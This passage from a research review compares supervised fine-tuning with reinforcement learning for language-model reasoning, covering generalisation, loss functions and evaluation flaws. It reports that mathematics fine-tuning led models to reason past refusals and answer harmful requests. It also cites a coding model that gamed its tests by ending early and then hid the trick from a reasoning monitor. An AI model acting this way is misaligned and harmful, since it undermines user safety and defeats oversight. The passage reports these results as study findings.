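| Number puzzles, full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Fine-tuning on the short human solutions made the model worse at everything in the table, including mathematics. A researcher who used only this dataset could easily blame SFT for a decline caused by poor demonstrations.

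The attempts at these Countdown-type number puzzles came from a capable model that checked its work and backed out of dead ends, whereas the failed attempts in Park and colleagues' demonstrations were random. Imitating the capable model's attempts improved programming and science scores, although the puzzles contain neither subject, so the habit of searching seems to have carried over. But InternLM2.5-20B, which was weaker at mathematics to begin with, gained almost nothing in mathematics from the puzzles.

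Model size made a similar difference. On the mathematics data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test and kept giving long answers.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems, with the same batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because total compute differed and RL is sensitive to reward design. The SFT model also learned from a larger teacher, Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model whose own training included RL.

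### A habit that also carried over

Training on mathematics also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. The training data contained no such requests, so this too is generalisation. On HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful instructions, the share of successful attacks rose substantially after SFT on full reasoning and much less after SFT on the final solutions alone. Both datasets had the same problems and final solutions, so the reasoning text caused the larger rise.

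Before training, the models often gave a short refusal. Afterwards, they might begin with a warning, reason that the request could be for educational purposes, and then provide the harmful details. Ren and colleagues searched for such phrases and found several of them in 67.3 percent of responses after training on full reasoning, 31.0 percent after training on write-ups, and 6.3 percent before training. Longer responses are more likely to contain these phrases, which may exaggerate the difference. But across the checkpoints of the model trained on full reasoning, attacks succeeded more often when the phrases were more common.

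Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles, and that it treats a refusal as another obstacle. If so, a developer can't assume that good demonstrations will transfer in good ways. The experiment doesn't show that SFT is worse than RL in this respect, because it compares two kinds of SFT data.

### One solution per problem or eight

RL usually trains a model on far more text than SFT does, even when both use the same problems. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, then evaluated it on mathematics and on twelve other tests in areas such as science, planning and common sense. During RL, the model made eight attempts at each problem. SFT at first used one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in total.

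The solutions came either from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, or from the model that RL had produced from Qwen2.5-7B. With either source, SFT roughly matched RL in mathematics, where the RL model averaged 50.9, but SFT fell behind on the twelve other tests.

Hou and colleagues then increased the SFT data in steps:

- **Solvable problems.** They kept one correct solution for each problem that RL had solved at least once. This left about 10,000 examples, yet general reasoning improved, perhaps because the discarded problems were too hard to learn from.
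- **Correct attempts.** They gave SFT as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had found, or 39,623 in total. General reasoning came close to RL's level.
- **All attempts.** They added 98,641 attempts with wrong final answers, for a total of 138,264 examples. SFT then matched RL if the solutions came from the RL-trained model.

The table gives average scores on the twelve tests, out of 100.

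| Training | Examples | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 33.8 |
| RL | eight attempts per problem | 43.8 |
| SFT, larger model's solutions | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's solutions | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, larger model's attempts | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's attempts | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger one | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

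More examples also mean more updates, so Hou and colleagues ran a check that held computation roughly constant. Training repeatedly on a smaller set of solutions worked less well than training once on the full set. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition helps. One possible reason is that a model needs several passes to learn long solutions from a much larger model, but not to learn text close to what it would write anyway. If so, Hou and colleagues may have underestimated the value of the larger model's solutions, since they made only one pass and used a fifth of Ren and colleagues' learning rate.

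Training on wrong solutions helped, which is odd because SFT makes such solutions more likely. Hou and colleagues argue that most of the steps in them are sound. One model they used as a judge rated the reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91 percent of a sample, and another did so in 82 percent. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong attempts with new correct ones did not improve the result. But if copying wrong solutions works as well as copying right ones, some of the improvement may have little to do with solving problems correctly. The model could be learning to reason step by step, or to finish with an answer the grading software can read.

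### Rare solution methods

Another explanation for the benefit of more data, from Hou and colleagues, is that a larger set contains more ways of solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each solution and merged the labels into a list of 138 methods, including the pigeonhole principle, generating functions and Vieta's formulas. A few were very common, and many were rare. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times.

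By this measure, the RL-trained model's solutions covered 101 methods with one solution per problem and 132 with eight. The model's attempts during RL covered 137. Part of the increase comes from the fixed threshold. A method that appears in one out of 500 solutions would occur about 29 times in a set of 14,512 solutions and about 277 times in a set of 138,264, so it would count as covered only in the larger set.

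A separate experiment by Hou and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained one model on solutions that used only the common methods and compared it with a model that had also seen rare methods. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question, the model trained without rare methods used them 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers, while the model that had seen them used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. Exposure to rare methods therefore affected how the model worked on questions outside mathematics. For this comparison, Hou and colleagues don't report how much the overall scores changed.

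Their theoretical argument uses a very small transformer. Each question can be solved by K methods, and the prompt contains clues that point to them. In training, all the clues appear together, so a model can succeed with the most common method alone. A test prompt contains the clue for only one method. After SFT, the model is reliable on methods that make up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations, but it succeeds at most half the time on methods that make up 1/K or less. With 100 methods, those thresholds are about 22 percent and 1 percent. With RL, the model learns all the methods equally, because each receives the same reward.

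This is the problem of many correct answers again, with the reference answers concentrated on one method. But the proof favours RL unrealistically, because it computes the reward over every possible answer. In practice, RL can reward a rare method only if the model samples it, which may never happen.

### Did imitation beat reinforcement learning?

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL, because the best SFT mixture scored 44.4 and RL scored 43.8. This difference is too small to support their conclusion. The standard errors are 0.42 and 0.43, so the gap of 0.6 is about one standard error of the difference if the two errors are independent. The standard errors account only for the choice of test questions. Each model was trained once, and another run might have reversed the order. The SFT mixture was also the best of five SFT datasets, judged on the same tests.

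On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best SFT model scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. The best mixture for this model contained equal shares from the two sources, so the 90 percent recipe did not transfer. Both experiments are consistent with SFT and RL performing equally well.

A tie still matters, because it shows that the SFT loss can produce a model that generalises as well as one trained with RL. But about 124,000 of the 138,000 examples in the best mixture came from a model already trained with RL on the same problems, so the SFT model was mostly learning to copy solutions found through RL. When all the examples came from the larger model, SFT scored 36.7, about seven points below RL. A developer following the best recipe would have to run RL first, and would then already have a model about as good as the SFT one.

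### How much of the gap is answer format

The scores on MMLU-Pro raise a different doubt. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2 percent in Hou and colleagues' tests, about what guessing would give with ten options. Its developers report 45.0 percent in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the two figures are 10.9 and 70.4 percent. The developers may have used different prompts or provided worked examples, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but differences this large suggest that the software often failed to find the model's answer. After RL, the model scored 45.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, almost exactly what its developers had reported before any RL.

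The SFT scores support the same conclusion. SFT on one solution per problem from the larger model scored 1.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, much lower than random guessing would. The mathematics prompts asked for the final answer in a box, whereas a common version of the MMLU-Pro test looks for the words "answer is" followed by a letter, so a model that had learned to box every answer could answer correctly and still get no credit.

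MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ are two of the twelve tests. The next table shows the averages with and without them for SFT with one solution per problem.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | All twelve tests | Other ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, larger model's solutions | 1.1 | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's solutions | 19.4 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
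| SFT, 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from the larger one | 21.3 | 40.1 | 44.5 |

Without these two tests, the 70 percent mixture needed only about 15,000 examples to match RL. Nearly all of the gap that the extra data was meant to close came from MMLU-Pro and its variant. Hou and colleagues report only averages for the larger datasets, so it isn't clear whether more data taught the model to reason better or to state its answers in a form the software could read.

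RL's transfer also looks smaller. About 88 percent of its ten-point gain over the untrained model came from four tests: MMLU-Pro, a variant of MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and a planning test. It gained an average of 1.7 points on the other eight.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in research on RL. They examined seven widely shared papers, most of which reported much lower scores for the untrained models than standard evaluations gave. In several cases, the model after RL scored lower than the original did when properly tested. By contrast, Ren and colleagues' MMLU-Pro prompt asked for a boxed answer, as their training prompts did, and their untrained Qwen3 models scored between 55 and 62 percent. This objection therefore applies less to their evidence of transfer.

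A wrong format is still a failure for anyone who depends on the output. It also resembles the failure in the navigation task, where the model kept using the form of its training answers after the instructions changed. The RL model had also trained with boxed answers, but it lost far fewer points on MMLU-Pro.

### What the loss adds to thin data

Most of the failures in this dispute disappeared or shrank when researchers changed the demonstrations but kept the same loss function. Varied prompts taught models to read instructions, written reasoning helped them with harder puzzles, and more solutions per problem exposed them to rarer methods. This is strong evidence against the claim that memorisation is built into SFT.

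However, a lack of variety in the training data can't explain everything, because the RL models in the navigation and card experiments also trained under a single rule. Reading that rule was no more useful to them in training than it was to the SFT models, yet they kept more of their ability to follow a new one. In Sokoban with moves renamed as random symbols, Qwen solved 55 percent of puzzles after RL and 22 percent after SFT on written reasoning, both with fixed prompts.

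The difference probably comes from when each method stops changing the model. SFT keeps raising the probability of "up" towards 1 and lowering that of every other name for the move, even after the model always chooses the right move. GRPO makes no further change once all the attempts at a problem succeed. As this explanation predicts, Lin and colleagues found that early in SFT their models usually answered in the form the new instructions required, but gradually lost this ability as training went on.

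Lin and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. On Sokoban with random symbols, a strong penalty raised Llama's success from 0 to 77 percent, but it lowered success on the original puzzles from 92 to 78 percent and did not help Qwen. Varied prompts raised Llama's success on the random symbols to 85 percent while barely lowering its success on the original puzzles. So the fine-tuning loss makes a model vulnerable to gaps in its demonstrations, and when a developer knows what the gaps are, filling them works better than adding the penalty.

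Gaps in the demonstrations are harder to fill when nobody has the missing solutions. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, a model trained with RL supplied most or all of the best demonstrations. Neither study tested SFT on an equally large and varied set of solutions that the original model had found on its own. That test would show how much of RL's contribution was just collecting good examples.

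## Training on the model's own outputs and adding rewards

Attempts to repair SFT help show which explanations of its failures are right. If changing one part of training removes a failure, that part probably contributed to it. Some repairs keep the demonstrations and change the loss. Others change the training text by having the model learn from its own answers, with corrections from a teacher or an automatic check.

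### A hidden weight in the SFT loss

In RL, each update follows the average of r(y) ∇log π(y | x) over answers y that the model writes itself. Here r(y) is the reward, and ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make y more likely. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, put the SFT update into the same form. Write g for the reference answer, and let r(y) be 1 if y is identical to g and 0 otherwise. Then the SFT update is

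∇log π(g | x)

= Σ_y π(y | x) × (r(y) / π(y | x)) × ∇log π(y | x)

= the average, over the model's own answers, of (1 / π(y | x)) × r(y) × ∇log π(y | x)

The second line sums over every possible answer, but r(y) is zero for all except the reference, so only the reference's term remains, and its two factors of π cancel. The third line rewrites the sum weighted by π as an average over answers sampled from π. SFT is therefore equivalent to RL with a reward for reproducing the reference exactly and an extra weight of 1/π. If the model gives the reference a probability of one in a million, the weight is a million.

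Wu and colleagues argue that this weight makes training unstable and causes the model to overfit to references to which it assigns low probability. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by p, the model's current probability for that token. Since p × ∇log p = ∇p, this gives the same update as the −p loss tested in *Beyond Log Likelihood*.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 mathematical solutions with plain SFT lowered its accuracy on the AIME24 competition from 6.68 to 2.48 percent, while training it with DFT raised its accuracy to 8.56 percent. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so these scores equal about 2.0, 0.7 and 2.6 solved problems. The difference is clearer across five benchmarks, where the model averaged 21.25 percent before training, 23.62 after plain SFT and 37.15 after DFT.

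The derivation alone doesn't show that the weight is harmful. A model sampling its own answers would almost never produce the reference, and the factor 1/π exactly compensates for that. The derivation also concerns whole answers, whereas DFT weights single tokens. When Wu and colleagues weighted the loss by the probability of the whole answer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 15.75 percent, slightly less than before training. Weighting each token by its own probability raised the average to 31.58 percent. Whole-answer probabilities are so small that they leave almost no training signal, so this isn't a fair test of the theory, but it does show that the practical benefit comes from reducing the weight of individual unlikely tokens. After DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Much of plain SFT's correction may therefore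 go toward matching the demonstrator's wording.

Results from the same work can be used to compare changing the loss with changing the training text. In one experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from about 140,000 of its own correct answers instead of the 100,000 demonstrations. The table gives its average accuracy in percent, compared with 15.92 before training and 32.00 after GRPO.

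| Training text | Usual loss | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| The model's own correct answers | 23.97 | 35.43 |

Both changes helped, and changing the loss helped more. However, Wu and colleagues sampled every answer at temperature 1. DFT concentrates probability on tokens the model already favours, much as lowering the temperature does, so some of its advantage might disappear if they sampled from all the models at a lower temperature.

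Better demonstrations can also matter more than a better loss. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the usual loss on about 46,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and the model reached 33.6 percent on AIME24. They allowed longer answers and used a lower temperature, so the score isn't directly comparable with 2.48 or 8.56, but plain SFT doesn't have to make this model worse.

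### Relying less on the reference when the model can solve the problem

DFT uses only the reference answer, so it can't account for whether the model can already solve the problem another way. *RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds this information. In its method, rollout-adaptive SFT, the model makes several attempts at a problem and a checker picks out the correct ones. The model then trains on the reference and the correct attempts together, and the reference counts less when the model succeeds more often.

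Suppose each correct attempt has a weight of 1, and the reference's weight falls linearly from 2 when every attempt fails to 0.5 when every attempt succeeds. With three attempts, the reference's share of the total weight is 100 percent if none succeeds, 60 percent if one does, 33 percent if two do and 14 percent if all three do. To save computation, the model attempts only problems of intermediate difficulty, judged by its loss on the reference. The method also keeps DFT's token weights and limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

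On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 13.48 percent after plain SFT, 24.19 after DFT and 27.72 after RASFT. With the 7-billion-parameter model, RASFT beat DFT by only 0.27 points. When Miao and colleagues added their method to the usual loss, without DFT's token weights, the smaller model's average rose by less than one point, to 14.38. Most of the improvement over plain SFT therefore came from the token weights.

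The model's own attempts seem to help a little. The average fell to 25.05 without them and was 25.53 when they were included but all solutions were weighted equally. However, changing the number of attempts moved the average between 26.37 and 29.33 with no steady trend, so chance may explain part of a difference of two or three points.

### Letting a teacher correct the student's own text

Both methods still train mainly on text that someone else wrote. On-policy distillation trains a student model entirely on its own text, which addresses exposure bias directly:

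1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. A teacher model reads the answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token, given the student's text up to that point.
3. Each token receives a score, ln(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. The update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then writes new answers.

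If the student writes that 7 times 8 is "54", and it gave "54" a probability of 0.5 where the teacher gives it 0.05, the token scores ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.30. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the student and 0.9 under the teacher scores +0.41. These scores can show which token is wrong, whereas GRPO applies a single reward to the whole answer.

The method also gives only a modest penalty to a student that learns just one of several good answers. Suppose the teacher gives A and B equally often and the student always gives A. Each of the student's answers then scores ln(0.5/1), a penalty of 0.69, whereas SFT on the teacher's answers would give this student an infinite loss because it never writes B.

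Agarwal and colleagues developed an early version of the method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2024). Averaged over students of different sizes, it improved the student about 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. Thinking Machines later applied the method to long reasoning. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 60 percent on AIME24, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70 percent. Thinking Machines estimated by extrapolation that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70 percent.

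### When the teacher reads text it would never write

A teacher model's feedback is useful only if it remains good after the student model makes mistakes. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this with a 0.6-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Training on only the first 30 percent of each answer's tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on only the last 30 percent taught the student very little.

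To see why, the researchers had the teacher finish answers that the student had begun. The teacher often reached the right result from a short beginning, but its accuracy fell towards the student's as the beginning got longer. This is the reversed exposure bias that Wang and colleagues had described. But it isn't clear how much of the fall reflects poor guidance from the teacher, since even a good teacher has little room to correct a wrong solution that is nearly finished.

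The proposed fix multiplies each token's score by a weight that starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the disagreement between student and teacher builds up. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, this raised the average on five mathematics and coding tests from 55.3 to 57.1 percent. The gain was larger early in training. After ten steps, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 49.3 percent with the weights and 42.4 percent without them.

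Agents that use tools have the same problem over many turns. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, call it the prefix trap. Let D be the total variation distance, between 0 and 1, separating the histories used in training from those the student reaches. Let E be the average error from treating the teacher's advice as ideal, and B the largest possible loss. At each step, the training objective differs from the ideal one by at most

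2B × D + E

Training on the student's own histories makes D zero, but E may be large because the teacher would rarely have reached those situations. Training on the teacher's histories keeps E small but makes D large. So fully on-policy training isn't always best.

Liao and colleagues therefore start from recorded teacher trajectories. The student reads the teacher's history up to some step and writes only the next action, and the teacher scores that action token by token. Training samples step t in proportion to κ^t, so early steps come up more often. If κ is 0.8, step 10 comes up about 13 percent as often as step 1.

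The student never runs a tool in training, which made each rollout at least four times as fast. On mathematical problems with a Python tool, the method did better than ordinary on-policy distillation when the teacher was much stronger than the student, and on search tasks it did about as well. On these tasks, much of the benefit of on-policy distillation seems to come from detailed feedback on the student's next action. If the main benefit were learning to recover from earlier mistakes, this method should have done worse, because the student never sees the results of its own earlier actions.

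### Rewarding each step for resembling the expert's

Sometimes a developer has good solutions to very hard problems but no teacher whose token probabilities are available. SFT may then copy the solutions badly, while RL may never produce a correct answer to reinforce. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, use the solutions to reward single steps:

1. Divide an expert's solution into steps.
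2. Give the model the problem and the expert's steps up to some point.
3. Let the model reason freely and then write the next step.
4. Compare that step with the expert's, ignoring the reasoning, and use the similarity as the reward in GRPO.

The similarity is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching elements in the two steps and T is their combined length. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The model can get part of the reward without solving the whole problem, and it doesn't have to copy the expert's reasoning.

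However, the reward measures how closely a step's wording matches the expert's, so a wrong step can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the expert's step is "Divide both sides by 3" and the software compares characters. The wrong step "Divide both sides by 2" scores 0.95, while the correct step "Multiply both sides by 1/3" scores 0.71. The problem of many correct answers now applies to each step instead of the whole solution.

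Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to about 1,000 hard problems. The table shows the mean, in percent, of seven scores from four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on full reasoning | 16.6 |
| RL | 24.5 |
| SFT on short solutions, then RL | 17.4 |
| Step rewards | 26.9 |
| Step rewards, then RL | 28.3 |

The paper reports an average of 27.6 for step rewards alone, but the seven scores it lists average 26.9. By either figure, this was the only approach that improved the model without relying on complete successes. The gain is small, and part of it comes from single attempts at 30-problem competitions, where two more correct answers raise the score by almost seven points.

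Rewarding the similarity of a whole solution, rather than of each step, gave an average of 25.9, so dividing solutions into steps helped somewhat. Deng and colleagues also discarded steps on which all the model's attempts earned nearly the same reward. Without this filter, the average was 24.7, almost the same as before training. The plain RL run had a similar filter and still didn't improve, so the filter and the step rewards both seem necessary.

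The improvement was larger in programming, where running and testing every attempt makes ordinary RL slow. Deng and colleagues made 134,000 training steps from 5,000 successful trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model fixed 14.8 percent of the software issues in SWE-Bench Verified when given the files that needed changing, up from 5.8 percent before training. A version that other researchers had trained by SFT fixed 8.4 percent, but they used different demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

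### SFT first, then RL

In that experiment, SFT damaged the model and RL did not repair it. Most developers still use SFT before RL because GRPO needs some successful attempts to learn from. If SFT raises a model's success rate from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts rises from under 1 percent to 57 percent.

Some researchers have tried to replace SFT followed by RL with a single stage that mixes demonstrations into RL, and several reported better results. Limozin and colleagues found that many of these comparisons relied on SFT models weakened by software bugs.

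The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software divides a batch of examples into smaller parts and adds up their contributions before each update. With one memory-saving option, DeepSpeed used only the first part's contribution. Other training software had a second bug: it averaged the loss within each part and then averaged the results. If one part had 100 tokens and another had 900, each token in the short part counted nine times as much as each token in the long part.

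Fixing the DeepSpeed bug alone raised the SFT model's average on six tests from 48.3 to 53.4 percent, and fixing both bugs raised it to 54.0 percent. The next table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks after the fixes.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best of five mixed methods | 53.2 | 21.5 |

The difference was much larger for Llama, which had seen less mathematics in pretraining. After SFT, about 60 percent of its attempts earned a reward at the start of RL. With the two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues ran themselves, the share began near zero and never passed 30 percent. This supports the idea that a model needs to succeed sometimes before RL can teach it much. The other three results for Llama came from the original papers, where the prompt was simpler.

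SFT followed by RL didn't do better on every test. On science and general knowledge, it averaged 59.9 percent for Qwen, while the best mixed method averaged 62.5. The comparison didn't include a mixed method applied to a model that had already had good SFT, which might work better still. The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024, so it may also have lowered SFT scores in other research.

Training with SFT before RL helps only if the SFT stage goes well. This two-stage method failed for Deng and colleagues but worked for Limozin and colleagues, who had about 46 times as many demonstrations and a model specialised in mathematics.

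### Using SFT only where RL fails

*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which presents one of the mixed methods, compares the effects of RL and SFT more directly. The paper sorts 1,000 mathematics problems by how many of eight attempts Qwen2.5-Math-7B got right before training. RL did better on problems the model had solved at least three times, while SFT did better on those it had never solved. SFT also made the model fail some problems it could solve before.

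The ReLIFT method trains a model with RL and collects demonstrations only for problems on which all the model's attempts fail. These demonstrations are correct solutions from a stronger model. When there are enough for a batch, ReLIFT does one step of SFT on them and returns to RL.

Ma and colleagues reported that ReLIFT beat SFT followed by RL, but when Limozin and colleagues reran ReLIFT, it averaged 48.8 percent, well below the corrected result of 57.0 percent for SFT followed by RL. Ma and colleagues may still be right that SFT has an advantage on the hardest problems. Limozin and colleagues suspect, but could not confirm, that the software bugs affected Ma and colleagues' SFT runs. If so, that advantage was probably larger than it appeared.

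### When too much SFT hampers RL

A developer also has to decide when to stop SFT, and the SFT model's score is a poor guide. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematical solutions for either 2 or 32 passes, then used the same RL on both versions. The scores below combine mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| SFT | Before RL | After RL |
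|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The version trained for 32 passes looked better before RL than the version trained for two, but ended up worse. Its choices varied much less, with an entropy of 0.024 compared with 0.184. Nearly identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. Lack of variety can't be the whole explanation, because the over-trained version received larger training signals during RL but its parameters changed less.

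The repair averages each parameter's values in the original and over-trained models, then restores the original values in the few neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions. Averaging alone brought the score after RL to 17.0, and restoring the neurons added half a point. The repair nearly halved the score before RL, which is further evidence that this score is a poor predictor of the score after RL.

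Liu and colleagues chose thirty-two passes, an extreme number, to make the effect visible. In their agent experiments with Qwen3-8B, the gap after RL between moderate and excessive SFT was only 1.3 points. They also tried DFT before RL on the 4-billion-parameter model, which reached 15.2. A loss that improves the immediate result therefore doesn't necessarily prepare a model better for RL.

### What rewards cost

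RL takes more computation than SFT because the model has to write many answers to each problem. Starting RL from a good SFT model can reduce that computation. Limozin and colleagues cut the RL stage from 500 steps to 50 and raised the learning rate, and Qwen still averaged 55.6 percent in mathematics. SFT and the short RL stage together used about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for the two mixed methods they reran.

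RL also needs a reliable checker, especially on hard problems. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 2 percent of wrong ones. If half of a model's attempts are correct, about 98 percent of the accepted programs are correct. If only 1 percent of its attempts are correct, about two thirds of the accepted programs are wrong, so training mostly reinforces mistakes.

Training can also teach a model to exploit a checker's weaknesses. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a coding model that learned to end its program before all the tests had run, which the software recorded as a success. When the researchers penalised the model for mentioning such tricks in its reasoning, it often kept using them without mentioning them. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the same problem, because it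 trains the model on whatever outputs the checker accepts.

### Grading without an automatic checker

No program can reliably check an essay or a piece of advice. On-policy distillation and step rewards avoid this problem by comparing the model with a teacher or an expert, but they then depend on how good that teacher or expert is. Another option is to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, but this requires many human judgements, which the reward model only approximates. A language model can also judge the answers, although the order in which it reads them may affect its judgement.

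A rubric makes judging more specific by splitting the grade into separate criteria. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 1 for clear wording. An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 6 of 9 points, or 0.67. Very different answers can still earn the same reward, which preserves RL's main advantage over a single reference answer.

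Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Rubrics as Rewards*. One language model used a reference answer to write a rubric for each medical or scientific question, and another graded a 7-billion-parameter model's attempts during GRPO. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, the trained model scored up to about 30 percent higher in relative terms than one trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall score. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which gives a model trained on rubrics an advantage. A model may also learn to mention every item that a rubric is likely to contain, even when doing so doesn't help the user.

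### Where plain SFT works better

Plain SFT has an advantage over DFT when a model has to learn facts it doesn't know. Wu and colleagues tested both on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine. Plain SFT raised accuracy from 31.24 to 36.62 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.14 percent.

This is the reverse of their result in mathematics, but it matches the result on the letter puzzles in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, where the usual loss also did better. In both cases, the model needs to learn tokens that it finds unlikely, and weighting the loss by probability almost removes the correction to those tokens. RL would have trouble with unknown facts too, because the model would have to guess the answer before it could earn a reward. A reference answer also leaves out much less for factual questions than in mathematics, since most factual questions have only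 one correct answer.
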